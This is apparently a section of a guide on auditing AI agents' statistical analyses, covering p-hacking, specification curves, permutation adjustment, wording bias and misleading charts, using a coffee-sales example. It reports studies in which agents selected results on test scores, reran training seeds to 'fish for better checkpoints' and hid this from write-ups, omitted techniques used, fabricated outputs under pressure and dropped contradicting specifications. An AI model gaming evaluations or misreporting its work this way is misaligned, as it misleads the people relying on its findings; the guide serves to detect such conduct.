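An agent can reach a false finding by p-hacking, without inventing or mishandling any data. In the coffee example, it could keep or drop Easter week, use all the shops or only the large ones, and adjust for the weather or not. These three choices already allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. If the agent reports only the one with the lowest p-value, every number will trace back to real code and real sales, but the result will be much weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many analyses the agent ran and what the unreported ones found.

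### How a few choices add up

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) made this problem widely known by showing that a few flexible choices, each easy to justify, can push the false-positive rate far above 5%.

More recent simulations put a number on each kind of choice. They come from *p-hacking-skills*, the documentation for an open-source tool called phack that audits searches through specifications. The tool simulated each strategy 4,000 times on data with no true effect. These are most of the results, with examples from the coffee analysis:

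| Flexible choice | Coffee example | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run the one planned test | 5.0% |
| Transform a variable | Use the logarithm of sales | 25.0% |
| Test subgroups | Look only at large shops | 21.4% |
| Stop when the result is significant | Add sales data week by week | 19.4% |
| Turn a number into categories | Compare shops with "high" and "low" sales | 19.0% |
| Choose among several outcomes | Use bags sold, revenue or profit | 16.6% |
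| Remove outliers | Drop days with unusual sales | 12.6% |
| Choose how to fill missing values | Use zeros, averages or predictions | 8.6% |
| Choose among statistical tests | Use a t-test or a rank test | 7.2% |
| Choose control variables | Adjust for the weather or not | 6.8% |

The exact rates depend on how many options each simulation allowed, so they don't apply to every dataset. Some choices raised the rate much more than others. Adding or removing control variables barely raised it, probably because the estimates stayed similar. When the simulated analyst used the strategies one after another, the rate reached 51%.

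### A search through data with no effect

The same documentation includes a larger example. Its makers generated a panel (a dataset that follows the same units over time) with a treatment effect of zero. They then listed 25,920 specifications that a referee might accept. These differ in features such as how they define the outcome, which control variables they include and how they calculate standard errors. The tool ran all of them in about twelve seconds.

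Of these specifications, 1,268 (4.9%) were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. The smallest p-value was 0.001, which would look like strong evidence if a report mentioned only that result.

To assess that p-value, the tool repeated the whole search on 200 versions of the data that also had no effect. It estimated a 0.637 probability that a search would find something at least as significant, so the original search's best result was ordinary for data with no effect.

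The list of specifications also shows that about 60% of the false positives came from specifications whose standard error treats every row as independent. In the coffee analysis, this would mean counting 120 similar days from one shop as 120 separate pieces of evidence. A reviewer who knows this can reject those specifications without counting the analyses.

An agent can get a false positive without running thousands of specifications. The tool also simulated analysts who tried one specification at a time and looked for an effect in only one direction. One analyst started from the planned analysis, changed one choice at a time to improve the result, and stopped once p fell below 0.05. This analyst reported a significant effect 64% of the time and tried about 25 specifications. Two other search methods gave rates of 49% with about 17 specifications and 68% with about 29.

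### When the agent's software picks the winner

Some research agents run several experiments, score them automatically and write up the one with the highest score. Luo and colleagues, who found the replaced datasets in Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, designed four controlled tests of how these two systems make such choices. The tests used an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so the language models couldn't have seen it in training.

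Each system had to pick four of 20 benchmark datasets on which to test its method. The datasets had random names, but the system could see the best existing score on each, which showed how hard that dataset was. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty groups 47.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% when the researchers removed the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a selection.

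The test for data leakage used secretly mislabelled answers, and neither system appeared to train on the test data. But the AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four runs where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. In all four, it had used partial or synthetic data.

To test whether the systems would choose the more flattering metric, the researchers let them report either or both of two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose the better-looking one. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was the better or the worse one. When the instructions listed the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted something else, such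 as training loss.

**Selection after seeing the results.** Here the researchers took 20 projects and picked five experiments from each, ranked from best to worst on every score. They asked each system's scoring software to choose one. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores (those from development) now had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. Each figure below comes from 200 choices:

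| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and the AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. This inflates the reported score just as reusing held-back data does, and it can happen without anyone deciding to mislead. The developers had given the scoring software access to the test results. Both systems are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but any system that generates several analyses and keeps the highest-scoring one can have the same flaw.

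### The best of many near-identical runs

An agent can also search for a better result without changing its method. Training a model usually involves random steps, so runs with different random seeds get different scores. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 5 runs will average 62.3, and the best of 20 will average 63.7. An agent that reports only the best of 20 runs can claim an improvement of almost 4 points over the average score of an equally good method.

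Recent models have done this knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a new technique for training language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen.

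When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show both recognized that this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

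After Epoch excluded the gains that came from reruns, Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch credited the part of the method that fell within the task with 15%.

Two newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training did better but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the human technique but didn't mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried the technique, abandoned it after several failed experiments and presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

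InnovationEval covers one very difficult task and a few agents, so it can't show how often agents do this. The same mistake can happen less deliberately in other projects. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some of the improvements that an automated research agent called autoresearch found were changes to the random seed. A different seed may raise one run's score without improving the method.

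The person using the agent can cause the same problem by repeating a request until the answer looks good. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) measured how much agents' results varied on four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variance came from repeating the same setup, rather than from changing the model, the instructions or the time limit. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in how they chose to measure the outcomes. If the coffee manager runs the agent ten times and keeps one report, the log of that run may contain a single analysis, even though the agent did at least ten.

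An agent that runs an analysis several times should report the average and spread of all the runs. If it reports its best score, the existing method it is compared with should get the same number of attempts.

### What a p-value can't reveal

Reviewers can't reliably detect a search from the p-values alone. A common approach is to collect p-values from many papers and look for bunching, an unusual number just below 0.05. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) found significant bunching in human economists' initial submissions to a journal. Since the journal had not yet selected among these papers, its decisions can't fully explain the pattern.

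Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes how the economist Scott Cunningham looked for evidence of p-hacking in all 651 AI-written papers from a Social Catalyst Lab project, in which agents evaluate the effects of policies and other programmes without human guidance. An OpenAI model analysed the papers. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a guide to Cunningham's posts, reports that Cunningham later retracted the main claim about p-hacking because it was an artifact of rounding. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether these agents p-hacked.

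Rounding can easily create a false pattern of this kind. Suppose a table gives an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 2.00, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. But the unrounded estimate could be from 0.015 to 0.025 and the unrounded standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio could be from 1 to 5. If many tables contain small rounded numbers like these, many results will appear just significant.

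In another post, archived by Personal Learnings, Cunningham describes the lab's agents as cautious and honest about what they find. This is an informed impression from reading their work, but a cautiously written paper can still omit 20 failed specifications.

Even a correct analysis of bunching just below p = 0.05 would miss many searches for a significant result. Data Colada distinguishes slow p-hacking, where each new analysis gives nearly the same p-value as the last (such as after dropping one day of coffee sales), from fast p-hacking, where the p-value jumps around (such as after switching to an unrelated outcome). In a slow search, p creeps downwards and tends to stop just below 0.05. In a fast search with no true effect, two successive p-values differ by 0.33 on average, and the first one below 0.05 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so there is no bunching just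 below the threshold.

The p-value in a single report is even less informative. An honest analysis can give p = 0.04, while the search through 25,920 specifications gave p = 0.001 when there was no effect.

### Why corrections need the true count

Statisticians have standard ways to correct for multiple tests, and agents can apply them. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski had Claude analyse simulated noise, and Claude reported a promising p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, Claude replied that it had run about 25 tests. It then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, got 0.019 × 25 = 0.475, and concluded that nothing in the data was significant.

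A reader who saw only the original result could not have made this correction. The corrected p-value is 0.019 with one test, 0.038 with two and 0.057 with three, so leaving out two tests is enough to make a non-significant result look significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Claude also applied, needs the p-values of all the tests as well as their number.

The number of tests in the log can also be too low. Claude found a p-value of 0.007 by comparing the two most extreme groups after seeing the pattern in the data. With five groups, for example, picking the most extreme pair amounts to searching all ten pairs, even if the agent formally tests only one.

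Even with an exact count, the Bonferroni correction is too strict when the analyses overlap. To be significant after 25,920 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 25,920, or about 0.000002, and many real effects would miss that threshold. Replaying the search on shuffled data, described below, accounts for the overlap.

### Counting the analyses in the log

The log is the best place to find analyses the report left out. In *Claude Code 50*, Cunningham points out that Claude Code keeps a record of everything it did in a project, including work it abandoned. Cunningham gave minimum-wage data to 300 Claude agents, and their records showed that some had quietly dropped specifications that contradicted the answer they had been steered towards.

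The reviewer should count every model the agent fitted and every test it ran. Counting scripts isn't enough, because one script can contain a loop that runs thousands of specifications. A practical procedure is:

1. Search the log and all saved code for commands that fit a model or run a test, such as `ols(` or `ttest_ind(`.
2. For each command inside a loop, work out how many times the loop ran.
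3. Include scripts that the agent later deleted or overwrote. The log usually still contains their code.
4. Add the analyses from other runs on the same data, including runs by other agents and repeated requests from the manager.
5. Compare the total with the number of analyses in the report.

Simply comparing averages can also count as a test. If the agent prints average sales for 12 regions and then tests only the region with the largest fall, it has searched through all 12.

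As with the other records of a run, software should keep the count where possible. The manager can provide a model-fitting function that saves the specification, estimate, standard error and p-value to a file each time the agent uses it. This is likely to work better than instructing the agent to keep count. In Akata's experiments, telling agents to verify their answers had little effect on whether they did, but giving them a verification tool changed their behaviour substantially.

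An agent can still bypass such a function by writing its own calculation, so the reviewer should also search the code. Good analysts try alternatives to see whether a result is fragile, so a high count isn't evidence of misconduct. The problem arises only when the report omits those alternatives.

### Drawing a specification curve

The report should list every specification that the agent tried. It should also include reasonable ones that the agent didn't try, since an agent could otherwise avoid bad news by never running them. A specification curve displays all the estimates in order of size, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. With only eight specifications, a table does the same job. These numbers for the coffee analysis are hypothetical:

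| Effect on bags per shop per day | p-value | Easter week dropped | Large shops only | Weather adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.9 | 0.033 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −4.4 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −4.1 | 0.07 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −3.9 | 0.10 | No | Yes | No |
| −3.4 | 0.06 | Yes | No | No |
| −3.2 | 0.06 | Yes | No | Yes |
| −3.0 | 0.10 | No | No | No |
| −2.8 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |

A p-hacked report would contain only the top row, where the price increase cut sales by 4.9 bags (p = 0.033). The full table shows that this is the most extreme of the eight estimates and the only significant one. The planned analysis is in the second row from the bottom.

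The table also shows that the choice of shops matters more than the weather adjustment. The estimates average −4.3 for large shops and −3.1 for all shops, whereas adjusting for the weather changes the average by less than 0.1. The manager should therefore ask why the report covers only large shops. The reason may be harmless, since large shops sell more coffee and can lose more bags from the same percentage fall. Even so, the result answers a different question from the one the manager asked.

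All eight estimates are negative, which is mildly reassuring, but the analyses share most of their data, so they aren't eight independent confirmations. If the shops with the price increase had a bad April for some other reason, all eight would show a fall.

A specification curve depends on which specifications it includes. Someone could add dozens of weak specifications to make a solid result look fragile, or dozens of near-copies to make a fragile result look solid. The person who commissioned the work should decide which choices are reasonable, preferably before seeing the estimates. The reviewer should also remove specifications that are clearly wrong, such as those that treat daily observations from the same shop as independent.

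### Replaying the search on shuffled data

A reviewer who has the full list can calculate a p-value for the search as a whole. The method repeats the search on data where any link between the price increase and sales is due to chance, and counts how often it does as well as the original. For the coffee analysis, the steps are:

1. Record the lowest p-value from the real data, which is 0.033.
2. Take the 35 shops in the final analysis and randomly reassign the "price rose" label among them, keeping 15 shops with the label and 20 without.
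3. Run all eight specifications on the shuffled data and record the lowest p-value.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the search 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose lowest p-value was 0.033 or less, add one, and divide by 1,000.

In Python, the calculation is short. Here `fit` runs one specification, and `shuffle_labels` reassigns the price increase among the shops:

```python
real_best = min(fit(data, s).pvalue for s in specifications)

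as_good = 0
for i in range(999):
    shuffled = shuffle_labels(data)
    best = min(fit(shuffled, s).pvalue for s in specifications)
    if best <= real_best:
        as_good += 1

adjusted_p = (as_good + 1) / 1000
```

If 109 of the 999 shuffles do at least as well as the real data, the search-adjusted p-value is 110 / 1,000 = 0.11, and the result is no longer significant. The Bonferroni correction would give 8 × 0.033 = 0.26, which is higher because it ignores the overlap between the eight analyses.

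As with held-back data, the shuffle has to keep each shop's days together, or the real result will look more unusual than it is. The method also assumes that any shop could equally well have received the price increase. If the chain raised prices only in city centres, shuffling labels across all shops would make the comparison unfair, but the code could shuffle them among similar shops instead.

*p-hacking-skills* reports a small check of its own version of this method. On ten new datasets with no effect, the best raw p-value was significant in eight, but the adjusted p-value in only one. When the datasets contained a true effect, the adjusted p-value was significant 90% of the time. Ten datasets are too few to show that the adjusted false positive rate is 5%, but the result suggests that the method can remove most false positives without hiding a reasonably large effect.

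The replay must follow the same rules as the original search. If the agent stopped as soon as it found p < 0.05, the replay should also stop at its first p < 0.05. If the agent searched 200 specifications and the replay includes only the eight in the report, the adjusted p-value will be too low. This method therefore depends on an accurate count of the analyses as much as the standard corrections do.

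Sometimes nobody can reconstruct how the agent chose its analyses, because the log is missing or the agent changed direction in ways no simple rule describes. The reviewer then has no valid way to correct the p-value and should treat the finding as exploratory until someone has tested it on new data, such as May's sales.

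## Testing whether the wording of the request decided the conclusion

The wording of a request can steer an agent towards an answer before it opens the data. The coffee manager could write "Estimate the effect of the price increase on sales" or "Show head office how much the price increase hurt sales". Both requests concern the same sales file, but the second reveals which answer the manager wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) treats resistance to such hints as separate from the ability to reach correct conclusions, so a capable agent may still lack it.

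### Biased estimates and biased readings

Leading wording can bias the estimate or the agent's interpretation of it. In the coffee analysis, an agent looking for harm might bias the estimate by dropping Easter week and the small shops, then report a fall of 4.9 bags. Or it might keep the planned estimate of −3 bags, which is sound, but write that the price increase clearly hurt sales, even though the interval from −6.5 to +0.5 includes zero.

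The eight coffee specifications leave plenty of room for a biased reading:

| Rule for deciding whether sales fell | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most estimates are negative | 8 of 8 | Supported |
| At least one estimate is negative and significant | 1 of 8 | Supported |
| Most estimates are negative and significant | 1 of 8 | Not supported |
| The planned estimate is negative and significant | p = 0.10 | Not supported |

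An agent that chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can reach either verdict without changing any numbers, so checking the numbers against the code would reveal nothing wrong.

### What happens when a request asks for one answer

Three experiments from 2026 varied the request and kept the data the same: *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues.

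| Experiment | Runs | What varied | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | 640 | The description of the research and the pressure for a significant result | Whether agents inflate estimates when the published effect is near zero |
| *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* | 4,946 | The agent's assigned attitude and the language model | Whether attitude changes the verdict when everyone estimates the same quantity |
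| Alizadeh and colleagues | 120 | A stated belief, or an instruction to seek support | Whether wording changes the estimates, the verdict or both |

Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex the data from four published political science studies with null or near-null results. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) says that the agents refused a plain request for significant results but complied with a reframed one. They inflated the results more when the study design left more analytical choices open. An agent's refusal of one leading request is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse another.

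*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* worded the request to its agents in five ways. The first three presented the hypothesis as implausible, plausible or neither. The fourth told the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The hypotheses concerned red cards in football, the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and television news and political views.

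The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking attitude than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. The programming data came from a randomised trial, so a strong study design doesn't by itself protect the conclusion from a leading request.

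### Why screening left much of the spread

An AI auditor screened every run in that experiment and rejected 34% of them for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder attitudes, but 53% and 57% under the two confirmation-seeking ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% under the neutral attitude to 48% under the most extreme one.

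Screening narrowed the gap between attitudes but didn't close it, because the auditor judged each run separately. Suppose a dataset allows ten valid analyses and three of them support the hypothesis. Agents that choose at random will report support 30% of the time, while agents that look for support can report one of those three every time and still pass the audit. The bias is in the choice among valid analyses, so it shows only when someone compares many runs.

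Human experts have the same difficulty. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions, yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of their 160 analyses. Its pass rate did not differ detectably between agents with opposing beliefs. Three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training each judged the same sample of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three accepted 31 of them (78%).

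### How the verdict can change without the estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed, and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral request and another 20 with an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The researchers examined the agents' estimates separately from their verdicts.

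| Result | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed, but the change in its estimates was small enough to be due to chance. It changed its methods, for example by reducing its use of ordinary linear regression from 60% to 22%, but this had little effect on the overall results. Even after the instruction, about three quarters of its estimates gave no significant support to the conclusion in the report.

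Claude Code mostly reached the conclusion favoured by the leading request by leaving out a rule for deciding the verdict. With the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the leading request, 8 of 20 did. The number of conclusions that cited a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Of the 12 leading-request runs with no rule, at least 10 declared support.

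In three runs, Claude Code loosened its standard instead. In one of them, it counted it as support that 16 of 18 estimates were in the expected direction, which is weak evidence because the estimates come from overlapping data.

This comparison uses the estimates from every model the agents fitted, so it would not reveal an agent that fitted a balanced set of models and then emphasised the favourable ones. A reviewer should therefore also check which estimate the conclusion relies on.

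Balani and Panda tested the reading step alone. A model received a fixed summary of results and only had to explain it, so it had no opportunity to search for another estimate. They combined four kinds of result with four instructions and collected 30 responses for each combination. An AI judge then compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table gives the share of responses that reached a wrong factual conclusion:

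| Results in the summary | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked to find significance | Asked to attack the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect explained by another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with enough data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, with too little data | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Most of the responses counted in the 100% figure correctly declined to claim an effect, but they then treated the small study as good evidence that there was none. The request to find significance had made the model overconfident in the opposite direction.

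The experiment used only one summary for each kind of result, so each percentage measures how consistently the model misread that summary, not how often models misread results in general. The results do show that telling a model to be harsh can be as damaging as telling it to find good news.

A leading request can also produce fabrication. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that had correctly judged that an analysis could not be completed. When the request pushed them to confirm the published findings, they invented plausible outputs and filled the gaps with numbers from the original paper. A business request such as "Check that last year's result still holds" could create the same pressure.

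### Whether a stated belief is enough

The evidence conflicts on whether a hint about what someone believes is enough to change an agent's conclusion, or whether the agent must be instructed to seek support. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts supporting that belief rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

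*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found a much larger effect on a similar question. Its agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a short statement of belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained after the experimenters shuffled the data to remove any link with immigration. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.4, and on questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight.

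The way the agents searched may explain the disagreement. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent had to fit 100 models in ten rounds and then choose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they saw more estimates, and it widened again when they made their final choice. Two agents saw much the same negative estimates, but one took them as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed them to differences between countries and added adjustments.

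Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide how much to search, and they averaged all of an agent's models. A belief stated in the request could therefore matter more when an agent searches for a long time and reports a single result. No direct comparison of the two procedures supports this explanation yet. Leaving beliefs out of the request takes no extra work, so the manager should do it whether or not the explanation is right.

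### Human analysts disagree too

Analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data without anyone having asked a leading question. The football data in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* came from a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, in which 29 human teams tested whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

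Human analysts' conclusions don't always match their estimates either. Breznau and colleagues ran the original immigration study with 73 teams, whose estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Researchers' beliefs seemed to matter little in the original football and immigration studies, but a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau linked beliefs about immigration to the models that teams chose and the estimates they reported. When Alizadeh and colleagues grouped the human teams by their views, the most anti-immigration third had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third. Yet in each group, only 2 of the 24 teams concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

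Repeated runs of an agent may agree because they share the same tendencies, so they aren't equivalent to a panel of independent experts. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) used AI models to repeat a study of 164 human teams and found that the AI analyses concentrated on a narrow set of choices. Alizadeh and colleagues found more variety. Codex's methods were about as diverse as those of the human teams, and Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 16 for a sample of human teams. But both agents used a narrower selection of countries than the human teams did.

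### Evidence from newer models

All three main experiments used models that newer releases have replaced, so the exact gaps may not apply to current agents. The oldest models are in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models.

The closest thing to a retest is *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), which gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, compared with about 5% for a single planned test. The results show that newer models still report false positives when someone asks for an interesting result, but not how much a neutral request would have helped, because the rates combine the effect of the request with the agents' ordinary tendency to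 explore.

Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how much the results influenced an agent's choice of analysis. They repeated the same request on many random subsets of the data, then compared how often the agent chose its original analysis when the p-value in the subset looked favourable with how often it chose that analysis overall. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the p-value looked favourable as it was overall, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

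An agent that promises to be careful may still favor significant results. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it wasn't.

### First check: read the whole request

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* argues that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data. For the coffee report, this means disclosing everything that could have influenced the agent: the manager's messages, the system instructions, any project files with standing guidance, and earlier conversations if the agent remembers them.

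Follow-up messages matter as much as the opening one, because a manager can start with a neutral request and then reply "that can't be right, look again" until the answer changes. The reviewer should take the messages from the log, since someone may have cleaned up a prompt before copying it into the report.

Reading a request can reveal pressure on the agent, but not whether that pressure changed its conclusion. For example, the same instruction reversed Claude Code's verdicts but hardly changed Codex's.

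### Second check: rerun with neutral and opposite wording

The reviewer can measure the effect of the wording by repeating the analysis with three versions of the request. The first is the original. The second requests only the estimate and its uncertainty. The third requests the opposite answer in terms as strong as the original's, for example "Show head office that the price increase did no harm". Each run should start in a new session with the same data, model, tools and analysis plan.

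Suppose the reviewer does five runs with each version. These hypothetical results show how to tell the two kinds of bias apart:

| Request | Biased reading: average estimate | Biased reading: runs concluding "sales fell" | Biased estimate: average estimate | Biased estimate: runs concluding "sales fell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence of harm | −3.1 | 5 of 5 | −4.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Neutral | −3.0 | 1 of 5 | −3.1 | 1 of 5 |
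| Asks for evidence of no harm | −3.0 | 0 of 5 | −2.8 | 0 of 5 |

If only the verdicts change, the manager can keep the estimate and rewrite the conclusion. If the estimates change too, the reviewer should find out which choices changed them. In this case, an average near −4.7 would suggest that the agent kept switching to large shops.

Running the request with the opposite wording helps show how much the agent's conclusion depends on wording, but it doesn't produce a corrected answer. In Balani and Panda's experiment, hostile instructions led the model to dismiss a real effect almost every time. The manager should base the decision on the neutral runs or the original plan, and use the other two versions to see how easily wording changes the agent's conclusion.

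A few reruns can detect only large effects. If the wording raised the true rate of "sales fell" verdicts from 10% to 90%, five runs of each version would give opposite majorities about 98% of the time. The reviewer would need about 250 runs of each version to reliably detect a shift from 15% to 25%. That is too many for most reports, although each analysis in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* took only about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

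The reruns can also miss hints outside the request. If the sales file has a column called `loss_from_price_rise`, the agent will get the same hint with all three versions.

### Third check: fix the rule for the verdict

The manager can prevent most biased readings by deciding in advance how an estimate becomes a conclusion. The rule should name the analysis that counts and allow for an inconclusive result. It also needs a threshold for effects too small to matter, which is a business decision. Suppose the manager would ignore any change of less than 2 bags per shop per day. Ordinary code can then apply the rule to the 95% confidence interval from the planned analysis:

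```python
if high < 0:
    verdict = "sales fell"
elif low > 0:
    verdict = "sales rose"
elif low > -2 and high < 2:
    verdict = "no important change"
else:
    verdict = "inconclusive"
```

The coffee interval runs from −6.5 to +0.5, so the verdict is "inconclusive" however the request was worded. A rule with only two outcomes would force the agent to describe weak evidence as either an effect or no effect. Many of the model's mistakes in Balani and Panda's experiment were of this kind.

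The rule can't correct a biased estimate, because it will convert any estimate into a verdict, whether it is −4.9 bags or −3. It also doesn't control the tone of the rest of the report. Balani and Panda found that hostile instructions changed the tone of 83% to 100% of responses, including many in which the facts were correct. The code's verdict should therefore appear word for word at the top of the report, and the reviewer should remove any later sentence that goes beyond it.

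## Checking the charts against the data

A chart can mislead even when every number in the report's text and tables is correct. There are three ways this can happen, and each needs its own check:

| Fault | Coffee example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The plotted values are not the data | The agent types daily sales into the plotting code, or smooths them and presents the smooth line as the records | Comparing the plotted points with the result file |
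| The drawing distorts correct values | Bars for 50 and 46 bags stand on an axis that starts at 44 | Redrawing the chart with ordinary axes |
| The chart leaves out something that would change its meaning | Bars show the fall from 50 to 46 but not the shops where the price stayed the same | Checking which groups, dates and sample sizes the chart covers |

Smoothing a line or adding a fitted curve is normal if it is labeled on the chart. The fault is presenting the curve as measurements, as agents in *PRBench* did with hand-fitted curves.

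Leaving out information can mislead readers as much as a bad axis. Bars for 50 and 46 on an axis that starts at zero would be accurate, but they would not show that sales also fell by 1 bag in the other shops, that five shops sent no records, or that the 95% confidence interval for the effect includes zero.

### The lie factor

The statistician Edward Tufte argued that the size of what a chart draws should be directly proportional to the numbers it represents. datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* gives Tufte's measure of how far a chart departs from this:

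lie factor = size of the effect shown in the chart / size of the effect in the data

Both effects are percentage changes. A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1, and a higher value means that the chart exaggerates.

Suppose a chart shows 50 and 52 as bars on an axis that starts at 49. The bars have heights of 1 and 3, so the second looks 200% taller than the first. The data rose by only 4%, so the lie factor is 200 / 4 = 50.

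For two bars, the formula simplifies to the first value divided by the height of its bar. With an axis that starts at 44, the coffee bars have a lie factor of 50 / (50 − 44) = 8.3, because an 8% fall looks like 67%. The result depends on which value comes first. On the axis that starts at 49, a fall from 52 to 50 would give 52 / 3 = 17, while the rise from 50 to 52 gives 50 / 1 = 50.

The lie factor also works for pictures. *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, on Edward Tufte's website, goes through Tufte's example of a newspaper graphic about fuel economy standards. The standard rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, or 53%, but the lines that represented it grew by 783%, which gives a lie factor of 14.8. Circles often cause the same problem. If an agent doubles a circle's diameter to show that sales doubled, the area grows by 300% for a 100% increase in sales, so the lie factor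 is 3.

### When an axis can start above zero

The axis of a bar chart should start at zero, because a bar shows a value by its length. The axis can start elsewhere for lines and dots, which show values by their position against the axis labels. Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* quotes Tufte's advice that a chart of data over time should use "a baseline that shows the data, not the zero point".

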